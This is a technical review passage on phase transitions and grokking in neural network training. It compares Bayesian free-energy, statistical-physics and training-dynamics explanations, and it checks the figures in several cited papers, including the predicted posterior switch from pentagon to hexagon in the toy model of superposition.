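Averaging the logarithm of the number of survivors solves this problem, because a rare training set with a huge count then has little influence. To compute this average, the replica method averages the count for several copies of the system at once, finds a formula that holds for any whole number of copies, and then lets the number of copies go to zero. The last step had no rigorous justification, and for decades the result was a well-supported conjecture.

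*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proves the replica formula for a broad class of one-layer models that includes this perceptron. It puts the jump at about 1.249, but does not rigorously bound the numerical error in evaluating the formula. More recent work, such as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), still quotes 1.245. With either value, the simple calculation predicts the right kind of transition but puts it about 16% too late.

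Seung and colleagues found that the simple calculation generally fails to predict the shape of the learning curve when no student can match the teacher. This is a serious limitation, because a network trained on real data usually can't reproduce its source exactly.

### Noise, and the students that nobody can find

Kinzel considers a student that learns by making random changes to its weights, favouring those that reduce the training error. The noise level T sets how often the student accepts a change that increases this error. The student eventually reaches equilibrium, where each setting of the weights has probability proportional to e^{−β × (training errors)}, with β = 1/T.

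When the noise is very strong, the bracket becomes s(R) − βα·ε(R). Noise makes each example less effective, so only the product βα matters. The error jumps from about 0.30 to zero at βα ≈ 1.69, or about 17 examples per weight when β = 0.1.

The poor solution remains a local minimum of the free energy until βα reaches 2.08. Between 1.69 and 2.08 it is metastable, so a student that starts near it can get stuck. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, also found that the perfect state coexists with a metastable one at intermediate amounts of data.

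Barbier and colleagues found a similar delay without noise. They analysed message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of every weight together with its uncertainty. It finds the teacher only when α is above about 1.493. An earlier replica calculation had identified this value as the point where the poor solution stops being stable, without linking it to an algorithm. When α is between 1.249 and 1.493, the examples determine the teacher's weights, but Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that would find them and suspected that none exists.

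Even in this very simple network, the posterior and the performance of a good algorithm jump at different amounts of data.

### What the jump depends on

The perceptron's jump disappears when its weights are continuous, as they are in most neural networks. Barbier and colleagues found that the best possible error then falls smoothly with more data. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* also describes learning as gradual with continuous weights and sudden with discrete ones.

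A rough version of the count shows why. With continuous weights there are students at every distance from the teacher, and the volume of those with error below ε shrinks roughly as ε^N. The entropy per weight is then ln ε plus a constant, and the bracket for small errors is approximately

$$\ln \varepsilon - \alpha\varepsilon.$$

This is largest at ε = 1/α. As α grows, the most common surviving student moves continuously towards the teacher.

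The rule that the network has to learn also matters. Haussler and colleagues considered students that answer yes only if every variable on some list is on. There are N variables, each on or off at random. If the correct answer is always yes, each example eliminates the variables that are off, about half of those remaining. After roughly log₂N examples, the list is empty and the student is perfect. In the limit of large N, the student jumps from no generalisation to perfect generalisation. If the correct answer is always no, the same class of students improves slowly, and the bound on their error has no jump.

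Barbier and colleagues studied a perceptron with ±1 weights that outputs +1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is far from zero in either direction and −1 otherwise. When both outputs are equally common, the best possible error drops from random guessing to zero at α = 1. The transition cannot come earlier for any rule with yes-or-no answers, because N unknown ±1 weights hold N bits of information and each answer supplies at most one. Message passing needs α above about 1.566 to reach zero error. An ordinary network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with far more data.

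The theory can also produce several jumps in a row. If the entropy has two separate peaks as a function of error, the student's error may drop to a lower level and later to zero. A small peak between two large ones may have no effect on the typical error, because the examples eliminate the smaller group of better students before they eliminate the larger group of worse ones. Haussler and colleagues call this shadowing. An intermediate solution can therefore exist without being the typical outcome at any amount of data.

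### Prediction error against a weight penalty

Yet Ziyin and Ueda found transitions in networks with continuous weights as they raised the weight decay. A simplified version of their argument shows why the transition is continuous with one hidden layer and abrupt with two.

Suppose that every weight in a linear network with D hidden layers has the same size b. The output multiplies D+1 weights together, so it is proportional to b^{D+1}. Up to a constant, the squared error plus a weight penalty of strength γ is

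$$\ell(b) = c_0\,b^{2D+2} - c_1\,b^{D+1} + \gamma c_2\,b^2.$$

The middle term rewards outputs that agree with the correct answers, and the other two terms keep the weights small. Setting all three constants to 1 makes the cases easy to compare.

- With no hidden layer, the loss is b² − b + γb². Its minimum is at b = 1/(2+2γ), which shrinks smoothly and never reaches zero.
- With one hidden layer, the loss is b⁴ − (1−γ)b². The best b is √((1−γ)/2), which reaches zero at γ = 1 without a jump.
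- With two hidden layers, the loss is b⁶ − b³ + γb². Close to zero b² is much larger than b³, so b = 0 is a local minimum for every positive γ. It becomes the lowest point at γ ≈ 0.47, when the other minimum is still at b ≈ 0.63.

The two-layer case therefore has two separate minima, and the transition is first-order because the global minimum switches from one to the other. The useful minimum exists up to γ ≈ 0.56, while the useless one exists for any nonzero weight decay. A deep network whose weights start near zero may be stuck there unless noise carries it over the barrier.

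For the full model with one hidden layer, Ziyin and Ueda proved that the transition comes exactly where γ equals the size of the average product of input and correct output, which measures how strongly the inputs predict the answers. The number of weights does not affect this threshold. Their tests also confirmed that replacing the squared penalty with one that grows as the (D+2)th power of the weights avoids the problem, because the new penalty is too weak near zero to create the useless minimum.

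Ziyin and Ueda call the weight penalty an entropy, but their calculation doesn't count networks. Because they take a limit in which random fluctuations vanish, their transitions are sharp even in small networks, whereas the perceptron's jump is sharp only for large N. Both results involve a balance between fit and simplicity, but simplicity means small weights for Ziyin and Ueda and a large number of equivalent networks for the perceptron. A large volume of nearly perfect weights does not by itself mean that the weights are small.

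### Grokking as a mixed phase

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applies the older statistical physics to networks with continuous weights and a trainable hidden layer. It assumes gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise, run until the distribution of the weights stops changing. This distribution is the Bayesian posterior for a suitable prior and level of noise in the data.

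In their first task, the correct answer depends on the input x only through its component z along one hidden direction:

$$y = z - 0.3\,(z^3 - 3z).$$

The linear part is easy to learn and the cubic part is hard. For each hidden unit, Rubin and colleagues track the overlap Φ between the unit's weights and the hidden direction. They use a mean-field approximation, which replaces the influence of the other units with an average. In the right limit, the hidden units depend on one another only through averages such as the network's remaining error.

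The probability of an overlap Φ is then proportional to e^{−dŜ(Φ)}, where d is the number of inputs and

$$\hat S(\Phi) = \frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{q}\left(b - \frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{q}\right)^2, \qquad q = 1 + 2(\sigma_w^2 + \Phi^2).$$

The first term is the prior's charge for weights away from zero, with σ_w² setting their typical size. The second term favours units that point along the hidden direction. It depends on b and c, the amounts of the linear and cubic parts still to be learned. The strength of this effect is

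$$u = \frac{P^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\, d\, M},$$

where M is the number of hidden units, σ² is the noise and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. More data raises u, while more noise or a wider network lowers it.

For small u, Ŝ has a single minimum at Φ = 0. The units fluctuate around zero, and the network learns the linear part gradually. At u ≈ 30.2, two more minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become equally deep, and some units move there.

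Each unit that aligns with the hidden direction reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the other units, so they do not all align at once. Rubin and colleagues compare this effect to vapour compressed in a closed container. When some of the vapour condenses into droplets, the pressure falls and the rest stops condensing, so liquid and vapour coexist over a range of volumes. Similarly, the network has a mixed phase in which some units are aligned with the task and others are still near zero. With enough data, the network enters a third phase in which nearly all the units are aligned.

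To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The smallest networks had 700 hidden units and 150 inputs, and were trained on 3,000 examples. The researchers varied the noise σ², since lowering it has a similar effect to adding data. The networks began to learn the cubic part at σ² ≈ 0.18, where the formula for u gives 30.2 with the smallest networks' settings. Before and at the transition, the measured distribution of Φ came closer to the theory as the networks grew.

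In the limit of infinite width, where the hidden units do not adapt to the task, Rubin and colleagues estimate that learning the cubic part would take about 500,000 examples, but these networks began to learn it from 3,000. This is probably because the easy linear part points the hidden units in the right direction, which then helps with the cubic part. Proving that this changes how the data requirement grows would take further work.

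The second task was addition modulo a prime, similar to the task in the original grokking experiments. The main results come from solving the theory's equations numerically, with 1,000 hidden units and the prime 401. The mixed phase begins at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the network's error falls by 30% between those values. Rubin and colleagues found the predicted weights consistent with an earlier study of trained networks. They added a special weight penalty to make the equations solvable, but a more natural penalty gave similar results in an approximate calculation.

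The calculation doesn't fully support the paper's title. The transition it describes is driven by noise, data or width. Training time does not appear, so the theory can't explain why a network takes 100,000 steps to generalise when all three are unchanged. Others have since compared that delay with the slow settling of a glass, which would not need a first-order transition. The main calculation also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and test performance, which defines grokking, and they rely on separate experiments with finite data to show it.

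In the modular task, the error stays constant until the mixed phase begins and then starts to fall, so its curve has a corner rather than a jump. The overlaps that are likely for an individual hidden unit do change abruptly. This is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that hidden units in a network with continuous weights can switch between distinct states at equilibrium, at a point predictable from theory.

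### Fixed ratio against fixed network size

The Bayesian and statistical-physics views both use free energy, but they keep different terms. When the network's size is fixed and the data grow, λ log n eventually exceeds any constant term. When the network grows along with the data, the logarithm of the number of solutions grows in proportion to N, so it can matter as much as the fit however much data there is.

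The ±1 perceptron is an extreme case because each student is an isolated point with no neighbours of almost equal loss, so λ is zero for every student. The short formula, nL + λ log n, therefore has no complexity term and is lowest for the teacher after just one example. The delay until α ≈ 1.25 comes entirely from the number of students, which the formula leaves in the constant, as in the earlier invented example of excellent and mediocre settings.

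With continuous weights, the two views can agree. In the continuous perceptron, the volume of good students shrinks roughly as ε^N, so λ ≈ N. The Bayesian formula for the generalisation error, λ/n, then gives N/P, which is the 1/α found above.

It is not obvious which limit suits a real network. The original grokking transformer had only about 0.012 training equations per weight, which is very far from a fixed network with unlimited data. This ratio is also far below the ratios near 1 at which the perceptron jumps, although a raw count of weights probably overstates how many the task has to determine.

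Zhang, Saxe, Advani and Lee argued in 2018 that competition between energy and entropy explains why SGD tends to end in wide minima. In their study of the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues claim that Zhang et al. misapplied the Laplace approximation.

The Laplace approximation treats the loss around a minimum as a quadratic bowl and calculates the volume from its curvature. In one dimension the width of the bowl is proportional to 1/√h, where h is the curvature. For the loss w⁴ from the previous section, h is zero at the minimum, so the approximation gives an infinite width. In a neural network, such flat directions can make the calculated entropy meaningless even if training error and entropy do compete.

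The perceptron calculation avoids this problem because it counts students directly. Rubin and colleagues do use a quadratic expansion, but they apply it to Ŝ as a function of a few overlaps, after averaging over the other weights. The expansion is sound as long as the curvature of Ŝ at each minimum is not zero.

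## The dynamical view: the optimiser's route produces the jump

The Bayesian and statistical-physics calculations leave out training time. The dynamical view is an attempt to explain the jump by the path a single network takes down a fixed loss surface.

### A jump from a smooth equation

Consider a linear network with one hidden layer, which multiplies its input by two sets of weights in turn. Its task consists of separate features, each a direction in the input that predicts a direction in the output. A feature's strength s measures how well it predicts. If one hidden unit handles each feature, with input weight u and output weight v, the network has learned an amount a = uv of that feature, and the feature contributes ½(s − a)² to the loss.

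Gradient descent with very small steps changes u at the rate v(s − a) and v at the rate u(s − a). If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

Learning is slow at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. It is slow again at the end, when little error remains. In between, a follows an S-shaped curve that reaches half of s at

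$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a(0)}-1\right).$$

If a starts at 0.001, a feature of strength 1 is half learned at t ≈ 3.5 and a feature of strength 0.5 at t ≈ 6.2. The table shows how these times depend on the starting value.

| Starting value of a | Feature learned | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Strong (s = 1) | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | Weak (s = 0.5) | 4.0 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
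| 0.000001 | Strong (s = 1) | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.000001 | Weak (s = 0.5) | 10.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 |

With the larger starting value, the loss stays near 0.62 at first, drops steeply, then slows briefly before the weak feature finishes rising. The two features' rises overlap, so the second plateau is only a shoulder in the curve. With the smaller starting value, there are two clear plateaus, the second at about 0.12 between t ≈ 8 and t ≈ 11. The rises take as long as before but the waits are longer, so starting closer to zero can make the drops look arbitrarily sudden.

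The loss falls at every moment of this process, which involves no batch noise and no barrier. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) credits Saxe and colleagues (2014) as among the first to observe this one-feature-at-a-time learning in linear networks.

### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus correspond to saddle points. At one, all the weights are zero, and at another, the network has learned the strong feature but the weak one is still at zero.

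In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied linear networks of any depth, without assigning a hidden unit to each feature in advance. They analysed gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise, in the limit where the random initial weights approach zero. They proved that the network leaves the saddle at zero along the path that a network with one unit per hidden layer would take. It then comes arbitrarily close to a second saddle, where it computes a rank-one map, meaning a map with a single feature.

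The proof assumes that one feature is strictly the strongest. With one or two hidden layers the result holds with probability 1, and with more it holds with probability at least 1/2. The full sequence, in which the network moves through saddles of increasing rank until it fits the data, is only a conjecture. The network might approach the second saddle from an unlucky direction, though Jacot and colleagues note that a little random noise near each saddle could solve this problem. In deep networks, the loss also has a different shape at the second saddle than at zero.

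The time to leave the first saddle increases sharply with depth. It scales as log(1/κ) with one hidden layer and as κ^−(D−1) with D ≥ 2 hidden layers. For κ = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, this is about 7, 1,000 and 1,000,000 time units with one, two and three hidden layers.

Their experiments agree with the conjecture. When a network with three hidden layers learned to fill in a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3, its loss had three plateaus. In another task, networks were trained on 20% of the entries of a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1. Those that started with small weights filled in the rest almost perfectly, while those that started with large weights ended with nearly full rank and did no better on the missing entries than a network that always outputs zero.

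The dynamical view seriously challenges the Bayesian view because it attributes the preference for simple solutions to the optimiser's route. The network learns a map of rank one first, then rank two, and stops when the map fits the data, which favours low rank without comparing volumes. At each step, the loss falls and the complexity rises. The Bayesian view predicts the same two changes at a transition, so seeing them together in a trained network doesn't show which explanation is right.

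The theory is weaker for nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* notes that researchers have observed several plateaus in deep ReLU networks, but that all earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence to linear ones.

### How far the next step reaches

In a nonlinear task, the length of a plateau can also depend on what the network has already learned. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied targets that depend on only a few of d inputs. In their main example each input is +1 or −1 at random, and the target is one of

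$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \quad\text{or}\quad z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

Both targets depend on the same four inputs, which the network has to find among all d inputs. The network can learn the first target in stages. It finds z₁ from the first term, which makes z₂ easier to find from the second, and so on. With the second target, it has to find all four at once. At the start of training, the gradient's correlation with a product of k inputs is about d^(−(k−1)/2). For d = 100, that is about 1 for a single input and 0.001 for a product of four.

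Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a target by putting its terms in order and counting how many new inputs each term adds. The leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes it as small as possible. The first target has leap 1 and the second has leap 4. They conjecture that SGD needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. With d = 100 inputs, that means about 100 steps for the first target and a million for the second.

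They also trained a network with 300 hidden units and 100 inputs on a target whose terms were products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant inputs. The test error fell in stages, with plateaus between them, as the network learned the terms in that order.

Abbe and colleagues proved the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs, and targets in which each product contains the previous one and adds a leap of at least 2. Unlike ordinary training, their method trains the first layer before the second and limits the size of the first layer's weights. For a single product, they also showed that training makes very little usable progress during the plateau. If training of the first layer stops too early by a logarithmic factor, a sufficiently narrow network can barely reduce its error, whatever its output weights.

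The conjecture distinguishes training time from the amount of data needed to determine the answer. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four inputs out of 100. Each noiseless example of the second target rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 30 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one, but SGD needs about a million. The perceptron has a similar but much smaller gap, since message passing needs more examples to find the answer than are needed to determine it.

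In this setting every step uses a fresh example, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise. The result explains plateaus like the one in the grid experiment better than it explains grokking. Abbe and colleagues suspect that reusing examples would reduce the number needed to about d^(leap/2), or 10,000 here, but they leave this to future work.

### Fixed features first, learned features later

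In grokking, the training loss is already low during the long wait. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain this by distinguishing two ways in which a network can fit data. In lazy training the weights move so little from their starting point w₀ that

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

In lazy training, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features, determined by the random initial weights, and training only changes how much each one counts. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. On this account, a grokking network first fits its training examples with the random features, which generalise badly, and learns better features later.

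Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on a target equal to half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. When the input has d dimensions, a lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to d² to generalise, while a network that learns features needs closer to d. Between these amounts, the network can fit the training data lazily but can generalise only after its features change.

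Under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, the test loss first rose, as the network used the linear part of its hidden units to fit a target with no linear part. It fell once the weights began to line up with the hidden direction.

Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output. In the experiments, a larger constant lengthened the delay and a small enough one removed it. The same adjustment removed grokking from a classifier of handwritten digits and from a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. Kumar and colleagues also varied how well the target suited the network's initial features. The network generalised at once when the match was good, grokked when it was moderate, and never generalised with the data it had when the match was bad.

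Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't predict how long the delay will be. But they produced grokking on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, no weight decay, and weights that grew during training. This rules out any general explanation that requires weight decay or shrinking weights. *Position* (2025), a paper about simplified linear models of training, treats grokking as the result of poor initialisation, which one can avoid by starting with smaller weights relative to the target.

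### Why the switch can be sharp

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) derived a time for the switch in networks with large initial weights and a small weight decay γ. The starting weights are κ times a fixed setting at which the network outputs zero. Early in training, weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so their size after time t is about κe^(−γt) while their direction hardly changes.

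A network with D hidden layers and no biases multiplies D+1 weights together along each path, so the effect of a small change in direction is multiplied by

$$\left(\kappa e^{-\gamma t}\right)^{D+1}.$$

While this factor is large, the network can fit the data with a tiny change in direction, which keeps it lazy. The factor falls to 1 at

$$t = \frac{\ln\kappa}{\gamma}.$$

After that, fitting the data requires a substantial change in direction, and weight decay pushes the network towards the smallest weights that fit the data. As κ grows, the switch becomes shorter relative to the time before it. The proof covers only smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks. It also shows only that the network reaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the smallest weights, and such a point may not have the smallest weights.

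One test trained a network on 256 examples, each with 100,000 inputs, of which only three mattered. Ignoring constants, the lazy solution needs about 300,000 examples to generalise, and the later solution about 100. As expected, the network fitted its examples quickly and generalised much later.

In another test, the network saw 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. The lazy solution fills in the rest with zeros. The training loss fell within about ten steps, and the test loss fell after about a million. For these settings, the formula gives roughly 230,000 steps, which is the right order of magnitude even though the theorem is exact only for very large κ.

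Lyu and colleagues also built a task where the same switch lowers test accuracy. With 32 training examples from a different source, the network reached 100% test accuracy, kept it for a long time, and then fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. The network had moved from a lazy solution that happened to suit the task to a solution with small weights that didn't. In the Bayesian formula, prediction improves on average when more data moves the posterior to a new phase, but improvement isn't guaranteed when the switch happens over time with the data fixed.

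Without weight decay, the modular-addition network still generalised eventually, but the change was no longer sharp. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) models grokking as a fast fit followed by a slow drift among solutions that all fit the data. It also describes the change as later and less sharp without weight decay, which is consistent with the slow climb in the original million-step run, where there was none. It is still unclear whether the size of the weights causes the delay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the link as a widely observed correlation whose causal direction nobody has established.

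### Trapped behind a barrier

Weight decay can also turn a saddle into a trap, as it does at zero in Ziyin and Ueda's networks with two hidden layers. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) measured how long a network takes to escape such a trap. They used SGD to train a linear network with three layers of weights and 170 parameters. The task had two features, of strength 0.9 and 0.8, so the network could be in a phase with neither feature, one, or both.

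These phases coexist over a range of weight decay β, which produces hysteresis, meaning that the network's phase depends on its history as well as its current settings. According to the paper's formula, a network that has learned the weaker feature keeps it until β rises to about 0.35. If β then falls, the network doesn't recover the feature straight away, because the state without it is still a local minimum.

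Ersoy and Wiesner used this effect to build traps. They trained networks at a high β until the networks had lost one or both features, then lowered β to 0.32 and waited for the features to return. An epoch is one pass through the 512 training examples.

| Starting point | Time until the network had both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Trapped with one feature | About 5,500 epochs |
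| Trapped with no features | Over 10,000 epochs, in two stages |

The escapes were abrupt, so a trap can produce a long delay that ends suddenly. But ordinary grokking runs start from random weights, and the network that started that way was never trapped. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary runs fall into such traps.

For the escape time τ, Ersoy and Wiesner borrow a law from chemistry,

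$$\ln\tau = \text{constant} + \frac{\Delta E}{T}, \qquad T \propto \frac{\text{learning rate}}{\text{batch size}},$$

where ΔE is the height of the barrier and T measures the strength of the batch noise. The law predicts that ln τ rises in a straight line with batch size divided by learning rate. Measurements at five learning rates, averaged over 50 runs each, fitted a line with R² = 0.991, where 1 would be perfect.

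This is weaker support than it looks. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the experiment tested only the learning rate. A lower learning rate slows training with or without a barrier. If τ were proportional to 1/(learning rate), the same five points would still give R² ≈ 0.91.

The slope of the line gives a barrier of 0.15, whereas Ersoy and Wiesner calculate a barrier of 0.003 along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in a space of 170 dimensions. But their correction for those directions is proportional to T. If the curvatures are fixed, dividing it by T leaves a constant, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The factor of 50 between the two barriers therefore remains unexplained.

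There is also a problem with β. The text gives 0.32 for the trapping runs, but the caption of the figure that shows them gives 0.03. In the paper's barrier calculation, a feature of strength s of which the network has learned an amount a contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s-a)^2 + \tfrac{3\beta}{2}\,a^{2/3}$$

to the loss with weight decay. For s = 0.8, having the feature and lacking it cost the same at β ≈ 0.295. At 0.32 the trapped phase would therefore have the lower loss, and the network would have escaped to a worse solution. The caption's 0.03 puts the phases in the right order. However, the barrier on the easiest path comes to about 0.028 at β = 0.32 and 0.00002 at β = 0.03, so neither value gives the published 0.003.

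A last experiment reproduced the grokking curve with only 25 training examples. The network started in the trap with one feature, and the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs before it fell. The stated batch size was again 64, larger than the training set. Unless the batches contained repeats, each step used all the data, so there was no batch noise to drive an escape.

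### A stability limit in the optimiser

In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) attribute the delay to the optimiser AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. Their explanation starts from a limit on step size. In a valley with loss ½hw², a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the network can't settle in the valley.

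AdamW divides each weight's step by √v + ε, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradient and ε is a small constant. The limit on the curvature then becomes

$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}\left(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon\right).$$

Acharya and Dhakal argue that the generalising solution lies in a valley too sharp for this limit when v is small, so the network stays in a flatter, memorising solution until v has grown enough to shorten the steps. On addition modulo 41, they found the generalising solution 721 times sharper than the initial limit. The delay was longest at this modulus, at about 200,000 steps. Networks failed to generalise below modulus 23 and generalised without delay from 67 upwards.

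The figure of 721 compares the curvature with the limit set by ε alone, as if v were zero, so its size depends heavily on the chosen ε. The networks also trained on all the data at every step, so the variance in this account is not batch noise. Acharya and Dhakal added artificial noise to plain SGD, but this did not produce full generalisation. They conclude that grokking on such tasks requires an adaptive optimiser. But Kumar et al. and Lyu et al. had already produced grokking on modular addition with plain gradient descent, so the account describes at most what happens under AdamW.

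Acharya and Dhakal describe the memorising solution as flat and vast and the generalising one as narrow, which conflicts with the usual free-energy explanation of grokking. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, the vaster one should hold more of the posterior, and the network would be moving to a phase with higher free energy. But they measured sharpness, which doesn't establish which solution has more volume. A valley can be steep in one direction and flat in thousands of others, and steepness alone doesn't change λ.

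### Where the path and the posterior disagree

Barrier crossing is the easiest of these mechanisms to combine with the Bayesian view. The Bayesian explanation requires a grokking network to be stuck in a metastable phase, and an escape law would predict how long it stays there. Further experiments are needed to determine whether the relevant barrier is in the loss or the free energy.

Saddles and the shift from fixed to learned features also explain when the jump happens, but they do not require a metastable phase. The size of the initial weights shows the difference most clearly, because it does not appear in the posterior and changing it leaves the free energy of every phase the same. In the two-feature example, reducing the starting value from a thousandth to a millionth roughly doubles the wait. In the formula of Lyu and colleagues, raising κ from 10 to 100 also doubles it.

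The final solution may still have the lowest free energy, in which case the two views are compatible. Free energy then identifies where training ends, and the path determines when it gets there. The two views conflict when learning a feature reduces the loss too little to justify the added complexity. Suppose a feature has strength 0.05, and learning it lowers the loss by 0.00125 and raises λ by 1. With equal constants, the posterior should leave the feature out until there are about 7,100 examples. Gradient descent without weight decay does not penalise complexity. Starting from a = 0.001, it learns half of the feature by t ≈ 39, whether the training set containing the feature has 100 examples or 10,000.

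## Does gradient descent make the jumps that free energy predicts?

It is easier to detect differences between the path of training and the posterior in a network whose phases are all known in advance, because every posterior sample and every stage of a training run can then be matched to a phase. The toy model of superposition comes close to this. Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for its loss, used it to find the critical points, and ran both a posterior sampler and SGD on the same task.

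### Six features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues introduced the model in 2022 in Transformer Circuits Thread. In one of their examples, the network passes five features through a two-dimensional middle layer. When the features are active most of the time, it keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When they are rarely active, it stores more than two with some interference between them, an arrangement called "superposition".

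Chen and colleagues took the sparsest possible case. There are six features, and in each example exactly one of them is active, with a size x between 0 and 1. The network has an arrow W and a bias b for each feature, which makes 18 weights in all. If feature i is active, output j is

$$\text{ReLU}\big((W_i \cdot W_j)\,x + b_j\big).$$

Arrows that point in similar directions therefore interfere with each other. Arrows at right angles or wider don't, provided that the biases aren't positive.

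Each polygon divides the plane among the features differently. The square has four arrows of length 1 at right angles, and it reproduces four features perfectly and ignores the other two. An ignored feature adds an average squared error of 1/3 whenever it comes up, so the loss is 2/6 × 1/3, or about 0.111.

The pentagon has a fifth arrow, so neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart. Negative biases of about −0.28 suppress most of the interference but cause some distortion. The error is about 0.016 on each of the five stored features and 1/3 on the sixth, which averages to 0.0687. The hexagon stores all six features with an error of 0.048 on each, about three times the pentagon's error on the five it stores.

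In these cases λ is half the number of directions in which changing the weights changes the loss. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions count and λ is 8.5. In the pentagon, the arrow and bias of the ignored feature can also vary freely, as long as the arrow is short and the bias is negative enough to keep that output at zero. This adds three free directions, which leaves 14 that count, so λ is 7.

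In a variant phase called 5+, the ignored feature has a bias of 1/12, its average value, so the network always guesses that average for it. This lowers the loss slightly, to 0.0618, but it constrains three weights again, and λ returns to 8.5. Squares can also have such positive biases, as well as dead corners, whose outputs never switch on. In Chen and colleagues' notation, each plus sign stands for a positive bias and each minus sign for a dead corner, so 4++− is a square with two positive biases and one dead corner. They catalogued 18 families.

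### The predicted switch at 601 examples

The formula for the critical sample size needs the differences between the hexagon and the pentagon. The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.02055 and its λ is higher by 1.5. For the constant, Chen and colleagues used only the prior, a standard normal distribution on every weight, which charges half the sum of the squared weights. The charge is 6.378 for the hexagon and 3.624 for the pentagon, a difference of 2.7535. The two phases are level when

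$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.7535,$$

which gives n ≈ 601.

To test this, they drew posterior samples at a range of sample sizes, with ten data sets at each size and six sampling chains per data set. They classified each sample by counting the corners of its polygon and its positive biases. Most of the posterior was on the pentagon up to about 600 examples and on the hexagon after about 700. Because this classification is sometimes wrong, they also grouped the samples by similarity and inspected the groups by eye, which confirmed the switch.

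The likelihood printed in the paper is proportional to e^(−½ × squared error), but the losses in its table seem to omit the ½. They must be full squared errors, since the square's loss is listed as 0.111 and halving the error would give 0.056. With the printed likelihood, the loss gap should be 0.0103 instead of 0.0206, which moves the predicted switch to about 1,317 examples. That contradicts the samples, in which the hexagon already dominates at 1,000.

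The sampler's code may have left out the ½, in which case 601 is the right prediction. But the paper's description of the sampling refers to the printed likelihood. If the code did include the ½, the constant must be wrong by about 5.8, a factor of about 300 in volume.

An error of that size is possible. For a basin that is quadratic in 2λ directions, the constant also contains −λ log 2π and half the logarithm of the product of the curvatures, and Chen and colleagues included neither. The first term alone would lower the difference by 2.76, almost exactly cancelling the prior's contribution. In the published calculation, each unit of error in the constant moves the predicted switch by about 55 examples, and without the constant the switch would come at about 445 examples. So the match to within 10% seems to be partly luck, and nobody has shown otherwise.

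The switch itself is better supported. The posterior moves from a simpler, less accurate polygon to a more complex, more accurate one as the number of examples grows. With five features instead of six, it moves from the square to the pentagon, again as predicted. In that case the 4+ square has a lower loss than the plain square but never dominates. According to the formula, this is because 4+ would overtake the plain square only at about 650 examples, long after the pentagon has become dominant.

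The sampler is designed to explore the whole posterior, but at 4,000 examples it got stuck in the wrong phase of a network with only 18 weights. Most chains started near 5+ and rarely left, and only one of these found the hexagon. This gives some reason to doubt that SGD explores the posterior of a large network.

### What SGD did on the same task

For the main training runs, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples, batches of 20, a learning rate of 0.005 and 4,500 passes through the data. They started each run at a square with a little noise added, because such runs are more likely to pass through several phases. Even so, only about a quarter of the 30 runs changed phase. They also started 400 runs from samples of the posterior for 100 examples, which still favours crude solutions.

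The loss curves plateaued at the losses of the catalogued polygons. In one typical run, the network went from 4++− to 4+ and then to the pentagon. The estimated λ rose at each drop in the loss. The phases that matter to the posterior are therefore the same ones that slow SGD. This is a success for the Bayesian view, although critical points of the loss should slow gradient descent on any theory.

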